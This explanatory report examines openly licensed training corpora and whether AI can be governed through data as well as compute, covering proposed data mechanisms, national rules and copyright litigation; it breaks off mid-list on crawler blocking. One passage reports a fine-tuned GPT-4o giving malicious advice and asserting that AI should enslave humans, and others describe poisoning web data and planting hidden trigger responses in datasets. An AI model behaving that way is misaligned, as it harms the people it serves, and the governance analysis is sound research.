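# Public-domain and openly licensed training corpora, and what they mean for governing AI through data or compute

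## Training data as a point of control

Most developers of large language models have trained them on text from the public web, much of which is still under copyright. Over the past few years, several groups have instead gathered books, court opinions, scientific papers, program code and government documents into open corpora and trained working models on them. An open corpus contains only documents that are in the public domain or whose owners have given everyone standing permission to reuse them.

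The groups built these collections mainly in response to copyright lawsuits and complaints about scraping without consent. The collections also matter for AI governance because some proposals would control the most capable systems, known as frontier models, partly through their training data. If anyone can lawfully download enough good text to train a strong model, withholding data may no longer slow or steer training, in which case governance of training would have to rest mostly on computing power.

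Training an AI model takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms, and computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a triad. Algorithms are the code that defines the model and how it learns from the data, and compute is the hardware that runs that code. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three.

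Training happens in stages that use different data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of unstructured text (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). A token is a word or a piece of one, about three quarters of an English word on average, and modern pretraining sets contain trillions of them. Post-training then uses demonstrations, human feedback and graded tasks to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. Web pages and open corpora are used mostly for pretraining, while post-training data often comes from paid workers, in an industry that Sastry and colleagues put at about $5 billion for 2023. Withholding data could therefore fail at one stage and still work at the other.

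### What makes an input governable

The case for governing AI through compute is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate compute, data, algorithms and skilled labour as high, medium or low on each of these four properties. Compute rates high on all four, and no other input rates high on any. Data rates low on detectability and supply concentration, and medium on excludability and quantifiability. Algorithms are as hard to detect as data and harder to keep from people, while skilled labour is weakest on quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, but concrete examples support them.

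An input is detectable if outsiders can notice large-scale use of it. The 2024 paper's example was a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Clusters have since become much harder to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, covers 99 sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment, roughly fifty times as much as the 2024 example. Text gives off no comparable signal. The Common Pile, one of the largest open corpora, is eight terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

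Detection has limits even for compute. Some data centres may sit underground or inside other industrial plants, and a satellite image of a building does not show which models its owner trains there. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which argues that governance should start from data, adds that compute can show that training occurred but not what data was used.

Excludability is the power to keep somebody from using an input. Whoever holds a chip can cut off its network or power, and a chip busy with one customer's job cannot do another's at the same time. Neither is true of published text, which anyone who has downloaded it can copy at almost no cost, even after the original host deletes it. Sastry and colleagues cite a precedent from algorithms, the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Data is still rated "medium" rather than "low",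 presumably because owners can keep it private instead of publishing it, and many do. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues complain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral released their models for download but not their pretraining data.

Quantifiability matters because a rule needs something to count. A regulator can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. A token total depends heavily on the counting rule. FineWeb, a web corpus that the AI company Hugging Face released, holds about 15 trillion tokens. While building it, the company tried stricter ways of removing duplicates from some 20 trillion tokens of crawled text. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, keeping one copy of each web address left 5.6 trillion tokens, and one of the line-by-line rules left 2.9 trillion, about a seventh of the original. Models trained on the stricter versions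 scored worse. A legal cap on tokens would first have to specify how to count them.

The supply chain for advanced chips also has several chokepoints, inputs that few parties supply and that they can withhold from those who need them. Epoch AI estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines made by one Dutch company, ASML. Four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of two other critical components, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, in 2025.

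Web text comes from millions of suppliers, but its collection is more concentrated. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a California nonprofit with a handful of employees that has crawled billions of pages since 2008 and gives the results away, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). Common Crawl is a weak chokepoint because it does not refuse anyone, many others already have copies of its past crawls, and a richer developer can run its own crawler. Pressure on it might shrink future crawls but would not recover the old ones.

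Web text does badly on most of these measures, and advocates of data governance do not really dispute this. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes data as easy to replicate and often hard to keep from others. The reason to govern data anyway is that it shapes what a model can do in ways that compute does not capture. *The Conscience Fallacy* points to fairly small models that match larger ones after training on sufficiently specific data. A rule based only on the size of a training run would miss them.

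### Three ways to withhold data

People who talk about withholding data can mean quite different things, and open corpora affect them differently.

A rights holder can refuse permission to train on a work, or charge for it, but this has force only where the law requires permission. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the CC licences, concluded in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) that copyright often permits AI training, so choosing a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it. In many jurisdictions, exceptions to copyright apply whatever licence the author picked. Elsewhere, courts are still deciding whether training requires permission, and the sums at stake are large. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the writers of pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

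An owner can control access to text by putting it behind a paywall, blocking the crawlers that collect it, or never publishing it. This control does not depend on how courts rule on training. In its later *CC License Guidance*, Creative Commons concedes that the only guaranteed way to keep a work out of AI is not to share it.

A developer, publisher or government can control training data by content, keeping out particular hazardous material such as papers on how to make a virus spread more easily. The aim is to limit what a model knows without stopping its training.

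Open corpora weaken the legal route most directly. A developer who uses only text that is free to reuse needs nobody's permission, so if a newspaper or publisher refuses, the developer loses only the use of that text. How much this loss matters depends on whether there is enough open text for the compute the developer plans to use, and on how good that text is.

The effect on access is more mixed. Nobody can recall an open corpus once it is published, and a website that starts blocking crawlers does not remove the copies people have already made. But an open corpus does not include the private material that companies buy or produce for post-training. If the decisive data is in that material, secrecy still protects it.

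Withholding training data because of its content has little to do with licences. The Common Pile includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, and an open licence allows anyone to copy a paper on viral transmission as freely as one on gum disease. A well-documented corpus makes it easier for a careful developer to find and remove dangerous papers, but it also makes it easy for someone else to put them back.

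These expectations could turn out wrong in either direction. The evidence has to come from how models trained only on open text compare with other models, what courts and website owners have managed to block, and whether anyone can hold back biological data when so much of it is already public.

### Which text counts as open

Several of those cases turn on licences, and people use the words loosely.

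A work is in the public domain if no copyright restricts it. Kandpal and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Copyright can expire, as it had by 2024 for US books published before 1929 (the cutoff moves forward a year each January). It may never have applied, as with text that US federal employees write in their jobs. Or the owner can give it up, usually with CC0, a Creative Commons tool. The preprint server arXiv applies CC0 to the abstracts of all its papers, including those whose full text remains restricted.

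Under an open licence, the copyright continues, and the owner uses it to grant everyone a standing permission. The usual test is the Open Definition, published by the nonprofit Open Knowledge Foundation. Under version 2.0, a licence is open only if it lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose, without a fee and without excluding any person or field of activity. The Common Pile follows version 2.1. The owner may still attach some conditions, chiefly that users credit the source (attribution) and release adapted versions under the same terms (share-alike). CC BY requires attribution, and CC BY-SA requires both.

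An open licence cannot exclude any field of activity, so a licence that allows everything except AI training is not open.

The same ban disqualifies two popular Creative Commons options. Open Knowledge's *Non-Conformant Licenses* lists NonCommercial (NC) licences as not open because they shut out business use, and NoDerivatives (ND) licences because they shut out adaptation. Creative Commons advises anyone who wants to follow its licences to the letter to keep ND text out of training data, and to use NC text only if every step, from copying the data to sharing the finished model, avoids commercial gain. Very few developers of large models could meet the NC condition.

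Some open licences are permissive, meaning that they set no conditions on how people license derived works. CC BY and the MIT software licence are permissive, while CC BY-SA, a share-alike licence, is not. The difference matters for AI if a trained model is an adaptation of its training text, which nobody has settled. If it is, then on Creative Commons' cautious reading, a developer who publishes a model trained on share-alike text would have to put the model under the same licence. A developer can avoid the question by refusing share-alike text, but would then lose Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which both use CC BY-SA. KL3M, another corpus for training language models, was built without share-alike text and ended up with almost nothing but government documents.

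### Collection licences and document licences

A collection's label may not match its contents. Project Gutenberg's e-books are a harmless example. Most of the texts are in the public domain, but the Project Gutenberg licence restricts commercial use, so Open Knowledge counts it as non-open. Removing the licence text and the Gutenberg name from a public-domain e-book leaves a text that is open.

Large web corpora have the opposite mismatch, which causes confusion. FineWeb, Dolma and TxT360 all carry the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which Hugging Face describes as permissive on its *FineWeb datasets* page. That is accurate for the collection, but ODC-By is a database licence. It grants rights in the database as a whole: its structure, its arrangement, and the extraction of large parts of it. Section 2.4, as reproduced in SPDX's *Open Data Commons Attribution License v1.0*,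 excludes copyright in the individual contents. Its example is a database of images, where each image keeps whatever licence it had before. People who apply ODC-By can add a second licence for the contents if they hold the rights to grant one, but Hugging Face does not hold those rights for pages that other people wrote.

The sample record in the *FineWeb Datasheet* contains a 69-token description of a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée, which Common Crawl collected from allrecipes.co.uk in October 2021. The record has nine fields, including the web address, the crawl date and a confidence score for identifying the language as English, but none for a licence. Whoever owned the copyright in the text before the crawl still owns it. FineWeb users must also accept the terms of Common Crawl, which warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that nobody may generally republish the crawled data unless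 fair use allows it.

FineWeb can be downloaded freely, but its text is not limited to public-domain or openly licensed work. Anyone with an internet connection can already get its 15 trillion tokens of web text, so restricting access to ordinary text has largely failed as a means of control, and it would have failed without openly licensed corpora such as the Common Pile. An openly licensed corpus matters to developers that need permission to train on copyrighted text and would respect a refusal. It adds little for developers that ignore copyright or work where the law permits training on any text they can obtain.

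## A proposal to govern frontier models through their data

Hausenloy and colleagues make the most detailed case for controlling frontier models through their data, while accepting that data is easy to copy. They published it in December 2024 and revised it in June 2025. Existing data law mostly protects the people who wrote a text or appear in it, through rules on privacy, copyright and discrimination. Hausenloy and colleagues ask whether rules on data could also keep a developer from building a model with dangerous abilities. They call this frontier data governance and define it as "the policies, practices and mechanisms that monitor, regulate, and control data" throughout AI development.

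The proposal starts from the data supply chain, because rules could apply to anyone who handles the data. Producers such as journalists, bloggers and researchers write the text. Aggregators such as Common Crawl and the big technology companies gather it, and processors, often teams inside AI companies, clean it. Developers then train models on it. Vendors sell data that the open web lacks. Getty Images and TIME license content, while Scale AI and Surge AI supply work by paid annotators. Evaluators test the finished model on their own datasets.

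An open corpus shortens this chain. Its makers gather and clean the text and give it away, so a developer can use it without dealing with any producer, aggregator or vendor. Rules on those dealings would then not apply.

### Three reasons to govern data

The first reason to govern models through their data is misuse. Somebody who wants a model to help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack can train it on specialised material. Limits on compute do not control what a model learns, and safety tests usually happen after it is trained. Several parties along the data supply chain can remove hazardous text before training.

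Hausenloy and colleagues also hope to prevent misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. They argue that careful data selection can prevent the worst cases, though they concede that filtering cannot guarantee good behaviour. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites an experiment that gives stronger evidence that training data can affect alignment. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code, and the model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. This is a reason to watch small fine-tuning sets closely, but it is weaker evidence about the trillions of tokens of ordinary text used in pretraining.

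The remaining reason, scaling, matters most for open corpora. Larger training runs need more text, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite estimates that developers could exhaust the supply of good public text between 2026 and 2032. After that, extra compute would bring diminishing returns. They conclude that this scarcity creates "natural control points", and that policymakers who control access to data could prevent models from growing faster than society can manage.

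Hausenloy and colleagues overstate how fast the need for text grows when they write that data requirements rise roughly in line with compute. The scaling studies that Gupta, Walker and colleagues review in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that the best model size and dataset size grow in equal proportion as compute increases. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. If both grow equally, each grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute requires about ten times more text. The need for text grows in line with compute only if the developer keeps the model the same size and trains it on more text, which some do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

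A control point also needs someone who can refuse access. When public text runs short, developers turn to publishers, platforms and other private holders, who can turn them down. But nobody can withhold text that is already in circulation, and an open corpus adds to the part of it that is lawful to use everywhere. Scarcity therefore gives control, at best, over whatever a developer needs beyond that stock.

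### The difficulties they concede

Hausenloy and colleagues name five difficulties with governing AI through data. Three concern how easily text spreads: it is non-rival (many developers can use it at once), often non-excludable (its owner can rarely keep people from it) and replicable. Data is also vulnerable, since an attacker can plant harmful material in later training sets by altering web pages that crawlers often visit. Finally, it is obfuscatable, or easy to hide, because a developer can encrypt a dataset or send it through covert channels.

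Open corpora worsen the problems of non-rivalry, non-excludability and replicability by design, since nobody has the right to withhold the texts in them. They help somewhat with vulnerability and hiding, because outsiders can search a published corpus for planted material, and a developer who names the corpus discloses what its model was trained on. Hausenloy and colleagues also worry that developers may start using other models to generate training data in secret, a concern that applies to all text, open or not.

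### Five mechanisms

They survey fifteen mechanisms, ten of which already exist in some form, and recommend five that they think people have neglected.

With canary tokens, data producers would have the first duty. A researcher publishing a dangerous method would embed a random string of characters in the document and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers which strings to look for, and developers would have to scan their training data and drop any document containing one. Searching for a known string takes little compute, even across a very large corpus.

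A developer who uses only a public open corpus could still run this scan. But it would find nothing in documents published before the scheme began, and most writers of public-domain books are dead and cannot tag them. Open licences would also usually let someone delete the token and republish the text. If the register of strings leaked, people could use it to find the most dangerous documents in the corpus.

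Under mandatory filtering, developers would run automated classifiers over their pretraining and post-training data and remove harmful material before training begins. Government safety agencies would write the criteria, and auditors would check the results. Developers already filter heavily for quality, as Meta did with small classifiers for Llama 3, so the new part would be the criteria. Running a large model over a whole training set is expensive, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest using smaller specialised models, or replacing the mandate with a voluntary partnership with developers.

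This duty applies wherever the text came from. An open corpus could make it easier to meet, because one careful round of filtering can serve every later user and an auditor can repeat it on the same files. The duty does not constrain a developer beyond the law's reach, who can download the unfiltered version.

Dataset reporting would require vendors, and developers above some threshold, to disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor, including the size, sources and composition of the data and how they filtered it. For a model trained on an open corpus, the report could be little more than a name and a version number. The auditor would know exactly what the model was trained on, and would usually have no grounds for objecting.

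The hard part is checking whether a developer has reported all its training data. *The Conscience Fallacy* recommends dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, but notes that neither this test nor a canary token proves compliance. An auditor needs a copy of the dataset to run the test, and can get one if the corpus is public. But a developer who reported an open corpus and secretly added other data would still pass the test for that corpus.

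Dataset security would require developers and aggregators to protect their training data, and the algorithms they use to generate synthetic data, with encryption, access controls and audits. Developers already protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, in this way. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a thief with the pretraining data could build a similar model, and that stolen post-training data could improve a hostile one. Anyone can already copy a public open corpus, but the duty would still protect a developer's private post-training data. That protection would be incomplete, because attackers can extract some training text by prompting the finished model, and there are few known defences.

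Vendors would have to run know-your-customer checks, like those in banking, to verify who is asking for certain datasets and report the buyer's identity to the government. The checks would not cover people who download an open corpus, because they are not a vendor's customers. The corpus's host could start asking for identification, but that would not affect copies elsewhere. The checks would still work for companies like Scale AI, which sell post-training data to clients they can identify.

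### What the mechanisms withhold

Canary tokens, filtering and security are meant to keep data from someone. Reporting and customer checks only give a government information, unless it can also block the training run or the sale. Canary tokens and filtering work only if developers remove documents from their own training sets. Security can stop people who don't cooperate, but only thieves, not the developer that holds the data.

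None of the five limits how much ordinary text a developer may collect, so the scaling argument has no mechanism behind it. Scarce text can be a control point only if somebody can refuse developers access to it, and Hausenloy and colleagues give nobody that role. The closest of the ten older mechanisms restricts access to dangerous datasets through licences, background checks and paywalls, but ordinary books and web pages are not dangerous datasets. Open corpora are therefore a strong objection to slowing AI by rationing text, but a much weaker one to the paper's specific measures, most of which concern hazardous content or private data.

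### Data as a better guide to risk than size

Lawmakers mostly decide which models to regulate by the compute used in training, sometimes also setting a minimum number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Gupta and colleagues think both measures are poor guides to what a model can do.

The proposal's evidence is mixed. On RefCOCO, a test of picking out objects in images, Google's PaliGemma scored 73.4 with 3 billion parameters, while a model called UniLSeg scored 81.7 with 170 million. UniLSeg specializes in this kind of task and PaliGemma is a general model, so the result is weak evidence about the broad abilities that size rules target. The proposal also cites an image-classification test on which researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while cutting the arithmetic by 42%. But the 42% cut is in the operations needed to process one image, whereas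 legal thresholds count the operations in an entire training run.

Gupta and colleagues' hypothesis about how models learn is more useful. They suggest that a model first acquires fluency, such as the grammar of a language or the shape of a valid answer, and that increasing its size helps most at this stage. After that, further gains in correctness depend more on the content of its data. A regulator who could find that turning point for a dangerous task could ask a developer to remove particular data instead of capping the whole model. The framework is still under development, and Gupta and colleagues do not report having found the turning point for any hazardous ability.

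For now, the proposal would rely on existing laws that cover sensitive material, such as personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material, and on standard dataset documentation. Neither requires withholding ordinary text, and open corpora make the documentation easier.

Their argument creates a problem for controlling data, though. If a small model needs only a small amount of well-chosen data to become dangerous, that data is easier to copy and hide than a web corpus. Hausenloy and colleagues also worry that data-efficient models would let people assemble dangerous datasets covertly. Gupta and colleagues add that rules on training data would miss documents that current models can receive after training and use to answer questions. They also say they would need to revisit their analysis if researchers learned to train capable models on very little data.

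### A public trust that licenses training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national public trust that would gather web text, user data and human feedback and license them to commercial developers. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue into funds for artists and others whose work the models draw on. The trust could also demand audits or limits on access to the models. The proposal is mainly about who profits from AI. One writer who withholds a few pages has no bargaining power, because no model depends on those pages, but a trust negotiating over most of the text might have some.

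The trust's bargaining power depends on how well a developer could do without its data. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a model trained on the trust's data and $8 billion from one trained on an open corpus. It would refuse any terms that cost it more than $2 billion. As open corpora improve, that gap shrinks, and the trust has less power to insist on audits.

Chan and colleagues warned of another form of this danger, that the trust would lose bargaining power if models learned to write good training text. They concluded that it might be best to set up the trust early. They were less worried about openly licensed text because it made up only a small fraction of Common Crawl, and they expected access to the rest to be the trust's main attraction. But a small fraction of such a large crawl could still be enough to train a competitive model.

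Developers can also get around the trust by scraping the web themselves. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping is infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists depend on it. They suggest a law requiring anyone who trains a commercial model on scraped text to get the trust's authorisation. Developers could legally avoid that requirement by using open corpora, unless the law covered those too. In that case, it would restrict uses that the owners of the text had already permitted.

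The trust would also need to know that its licensees trained only on its data. Chan and colleagues propose planting hidden signatures in the data, so that a model trained on it gives secret answers to secret questions. This would let the regulator make use of data's vulnerability to tampering. In an earlier experiment, altering 0.01% of an image dataset was enough to plant a chosen response. They also propose that the developer hand over saved copies of the model from different points in training, so that the trust could repeat selected stretches and compare the results. This could check whether a developer's dataset report is complete, which reporting alone cannot do, including for a model trained on an open corpus. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be expensive and that no version yet has a formal security guarantee.

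### What governments and developers have adopted

China has adopted rules resembling several of these mechanisms. A draft of its national standard for generative AI services, translated in ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told providers to assess each source before collecting from it and not to use any source in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or "unhealthy". The final version adds procedures for excluding personal information, and copyrighted works that the developer lacks permission to use. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes with a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce in such a competitive industry.

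A companion standard comes closer to dataset reporting. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and requires developers to label every data sample with details such as its web address and the name of its dataset, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. An open corpus with good records would make this simple. The Chinese rules also show a risk in letting governments write filtering criteria, since CSET points out that safety in the draft of this standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

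India has considered something like the public trust. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a compulsory licence covering all lawfully accessed copyrighted works, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI Copyright Licensing* (2025). Rights holders could not opt out, and AI companies would pay a fixed percentage of their global revenue to a central body. Companies that trained only on open text could avoid the royalty entirely if it applied only to models trained on protected works, but not if it applied to every commercial model. The committee promised a second paper within two months, but it had not appeared by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

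Anthropic has taken a small step toward governing models through their data. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites the company's commitment to check internally for training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude, once its models reach a set level of skill at AI research. Outsiders cannot verify that check.

### Replies since the proposal

Researchers do not agree on whether to govern AI through data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the older view that controls on compute are feasible in ways that controls on data are not. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if each increase in scale brings smaller gains, developers with modest hardware will come close to the frontier, which is a reason to look beyond compute. It lists data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as possible new targets for regulation but does not explain how regulators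 would control data. Thakur and Hausenloy, who co-wrote the original proposal, have since grown more cautious. They warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that generated text may weaken both data and compute governance.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) proposes governing data and compute together. Governments would decide in advance what data developers may use and for what purposes. Compute monitoring would reveal large training runs, canary tokens and dataset inference would give evidence of what went into them, and a national licensing body would deal with breaches. Unlike the 2024 proposal, this one includes an authority that can refuse permission. A developer who trained only on an open corpus would face little copyright risk under such a regime, but the regulator could still ask whether the corpus contained hazardous material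 and limit the size of the run.

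## Copyright suits and website blocks

A licensing body of that kind is still only a proposal. Copyright owners and website operators already refuse data to AI developers, by suing or by blocking the crawlers that collect text. They mostly want payment, credit or smaller server bills, and did not set out to govern AI risk. But if anyone is withholding ordinary text from frontier developers today, it is these two groups, so their record is the best available evidence on whether data can serve as a chokepoint.

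### The claim that it would be impossible

In written evidence made public in January 2024, OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". It said this was because copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model trained only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

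OpenAI's claim that leading models cannot be trained without copyrighted material is close to true if read literally, but it settles little because openly licensed text such as Wikipedia is copyrighted too. OpenAI's comparison with century-old books left out such text. The more important claim for governance is the narrower one that training a leading model requires text whose owners have not agreed to its use. The Common Pile project has since tested that claim, at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had a reason to overstate, since authors were already suing it and a necessary practice is easier to defend.

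By then, rights holders had shown that they could force a dataset offline, but that doing so achieved little. In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources meant to let people outside the big companies train language models. One source was Books3, about 197,000 books from a pirate site. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the host to remove Books3, and the Pile's original download link stopped working too. Copies of both kept circulating. Meta had already trained its first Llama model on Books3, and Anthropic had downloaded it. The takedown mostly hurt people who wanted to use the collection openly and name it in their papers.

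### Bought books and pirated books

Whether a US copyright owner can stop a developer from copying a work depends on fair use, the main exception to the owner's control over copying. A judge weighs four factors. The first is the purpose of the use, especially whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. The others are the nature of the work (a novel gets more protection than a list of facts), how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The law sets no weights for these factors, so two judges can disagree about similar facts. *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (Ohio State University Libraries, 2026) explains that purpose and market effect played a large role in the first two rulings on large language models.

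The first of these was Bartz v. Anthropic. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on each of the company's actions separately.

Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and he did not consider it a close question. The training had enabled Claude to produce new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user a copy of their work. They argued that Claude would help people write competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write has the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

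He also approved of how Anthropic treated the books it bought. The company had bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic owned, so the number of copies had not grown.

Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent central library. Alsup refused to excuse this, whatever the company later did with the books. He wrote that buying a copy afterwards would not cancel the liability but might reduce the damages.

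On Alsup's reasoning, an author has almost no power to keep a published book out of a model, because a developer can buy one used copy and scan it. But the developer cannot steal the book. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 books in the case. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to AP (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the sum was too small. No larger US copyright settlement is known.

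The settlement did very little to restrain AI development. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The payment covers past conduct and does not license future training. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic announced both the settlement and $13 billion in new investment.

### Rulings that point the other way

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a similar suit over books and the Llama models. He reached the same result but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. In his view, a model can hurt authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it copies none of their sentences, and this would make training unlawful in many circumstances. Meta won because the plaintiffs had not presented evidence of such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the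 holding as "usually not fair use", with an exception for poor lawyering. Both judges confined their rulings to the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

The developer lost outright in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a case that bears directly on open corpora. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for legal questions. It already had about ten million court opinions, which nobody owned, but it lacked examples of which passages answered which questions. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote some 25,000 memos for it, each pairing a question with four to six passages that the drafters graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The trial judge found that they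 had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could find otherwise.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the panel that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use was unfair, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

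Ross had all the public-domain text it needed but lost over its labelled examples, which are closer to what language-model developers now use in post-training. The drafters could have written their questions from the opinions, but the headnotes were "an easy way" to frame them, a phrase Montgomery-Reeves quotes from the evidence. A developer who starts from open text and pays people to write new examples would avoid Ross's problem.

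Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Ross's system only returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text. The panel stressed this, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The writers' group Authors Alliance thinks the panel got it wrong, and its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the panel's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If a headnote closely follows the court's own sentence, there may be few other ways to make the point.

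### Where the US cases stand

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counts 138 US copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August 2026. Bartz is over. Kadrey has had no early appeal on fair use, and a trial is due on other issues. The only appeal ruling among the main cases is therefore about a search engine, and the remaining generative AI cases are still before trial judges.

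The biggest copyright case is probably the group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, which includes those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November. The publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the judge awarded $750 for each work, the bill would be about $8 billion, more than five times Anthropic's.

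The US government has filed in support of fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither party. It told Stein that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not.

In California, Judge Eumi Lee is deciding whether Anthropic could train Claude on song lyrics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the music publishers' lawyer told her Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for lyrics in six months and, using Chhabria's theory of harm, argued that generated songs could crowd out human ones. Lee seemed open to the fair-use defence on 21 October, but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November a California judge dismissed music publishers'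 claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The effect of a publishers' win on AI governance would depend mainly on the remedy. Damages only make training more expensive. The New York Times also asked, in its original complaint, for the destruction of models trained on its articles, which would let a court undo a training run. In Bartz, neither Alsup's ruling nor the settlement required any model to be destroyed, and the closest precedent, Ross, involved a company that had already shut down.

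### Europe

European judges start from a different exception, an EU rule that lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. A developer that obeys the opt-outs loses some of its text. In GEMA v. OpenAI, brought by a German music-rights society, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics inside the model and by reproducing them for users. The EU Court of Justice case Like Company v. Google concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about chatbot answers based on its articles. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation for Creative Commons, summarises its outcome as permitting training under the mining exception while leaving the outputs open to challenge. She also lists a British decision, Getty Images v. Stability AI, which rejected the theory that a model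 contains copies, on the ground that an image model does not store the works. The theory matters because a model that contains a copy could itself be unlawful to distribute. But it applies only to works the model has memorised, and a developer can reduce memorisation while still training on the text.

### How websites refuse crawlers

Many site owners are refusing crawlers without waiting for the courts to rule. They have four main ways to do this, which differ mostly in how easily a crawler can ignore them.

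- **robots.txt** is a plain text file that a site owner places at the root of the site. It names crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the pages each should leave alone. It dates from 1994 and relies on good manners, since nothing in it stops a crawler from fetching a page.
- **Terms of service** can forbid scraping or AI training by contract. A visitor who never logs in may never have agreed to them. In 2024 a California judge held that Meta's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out.
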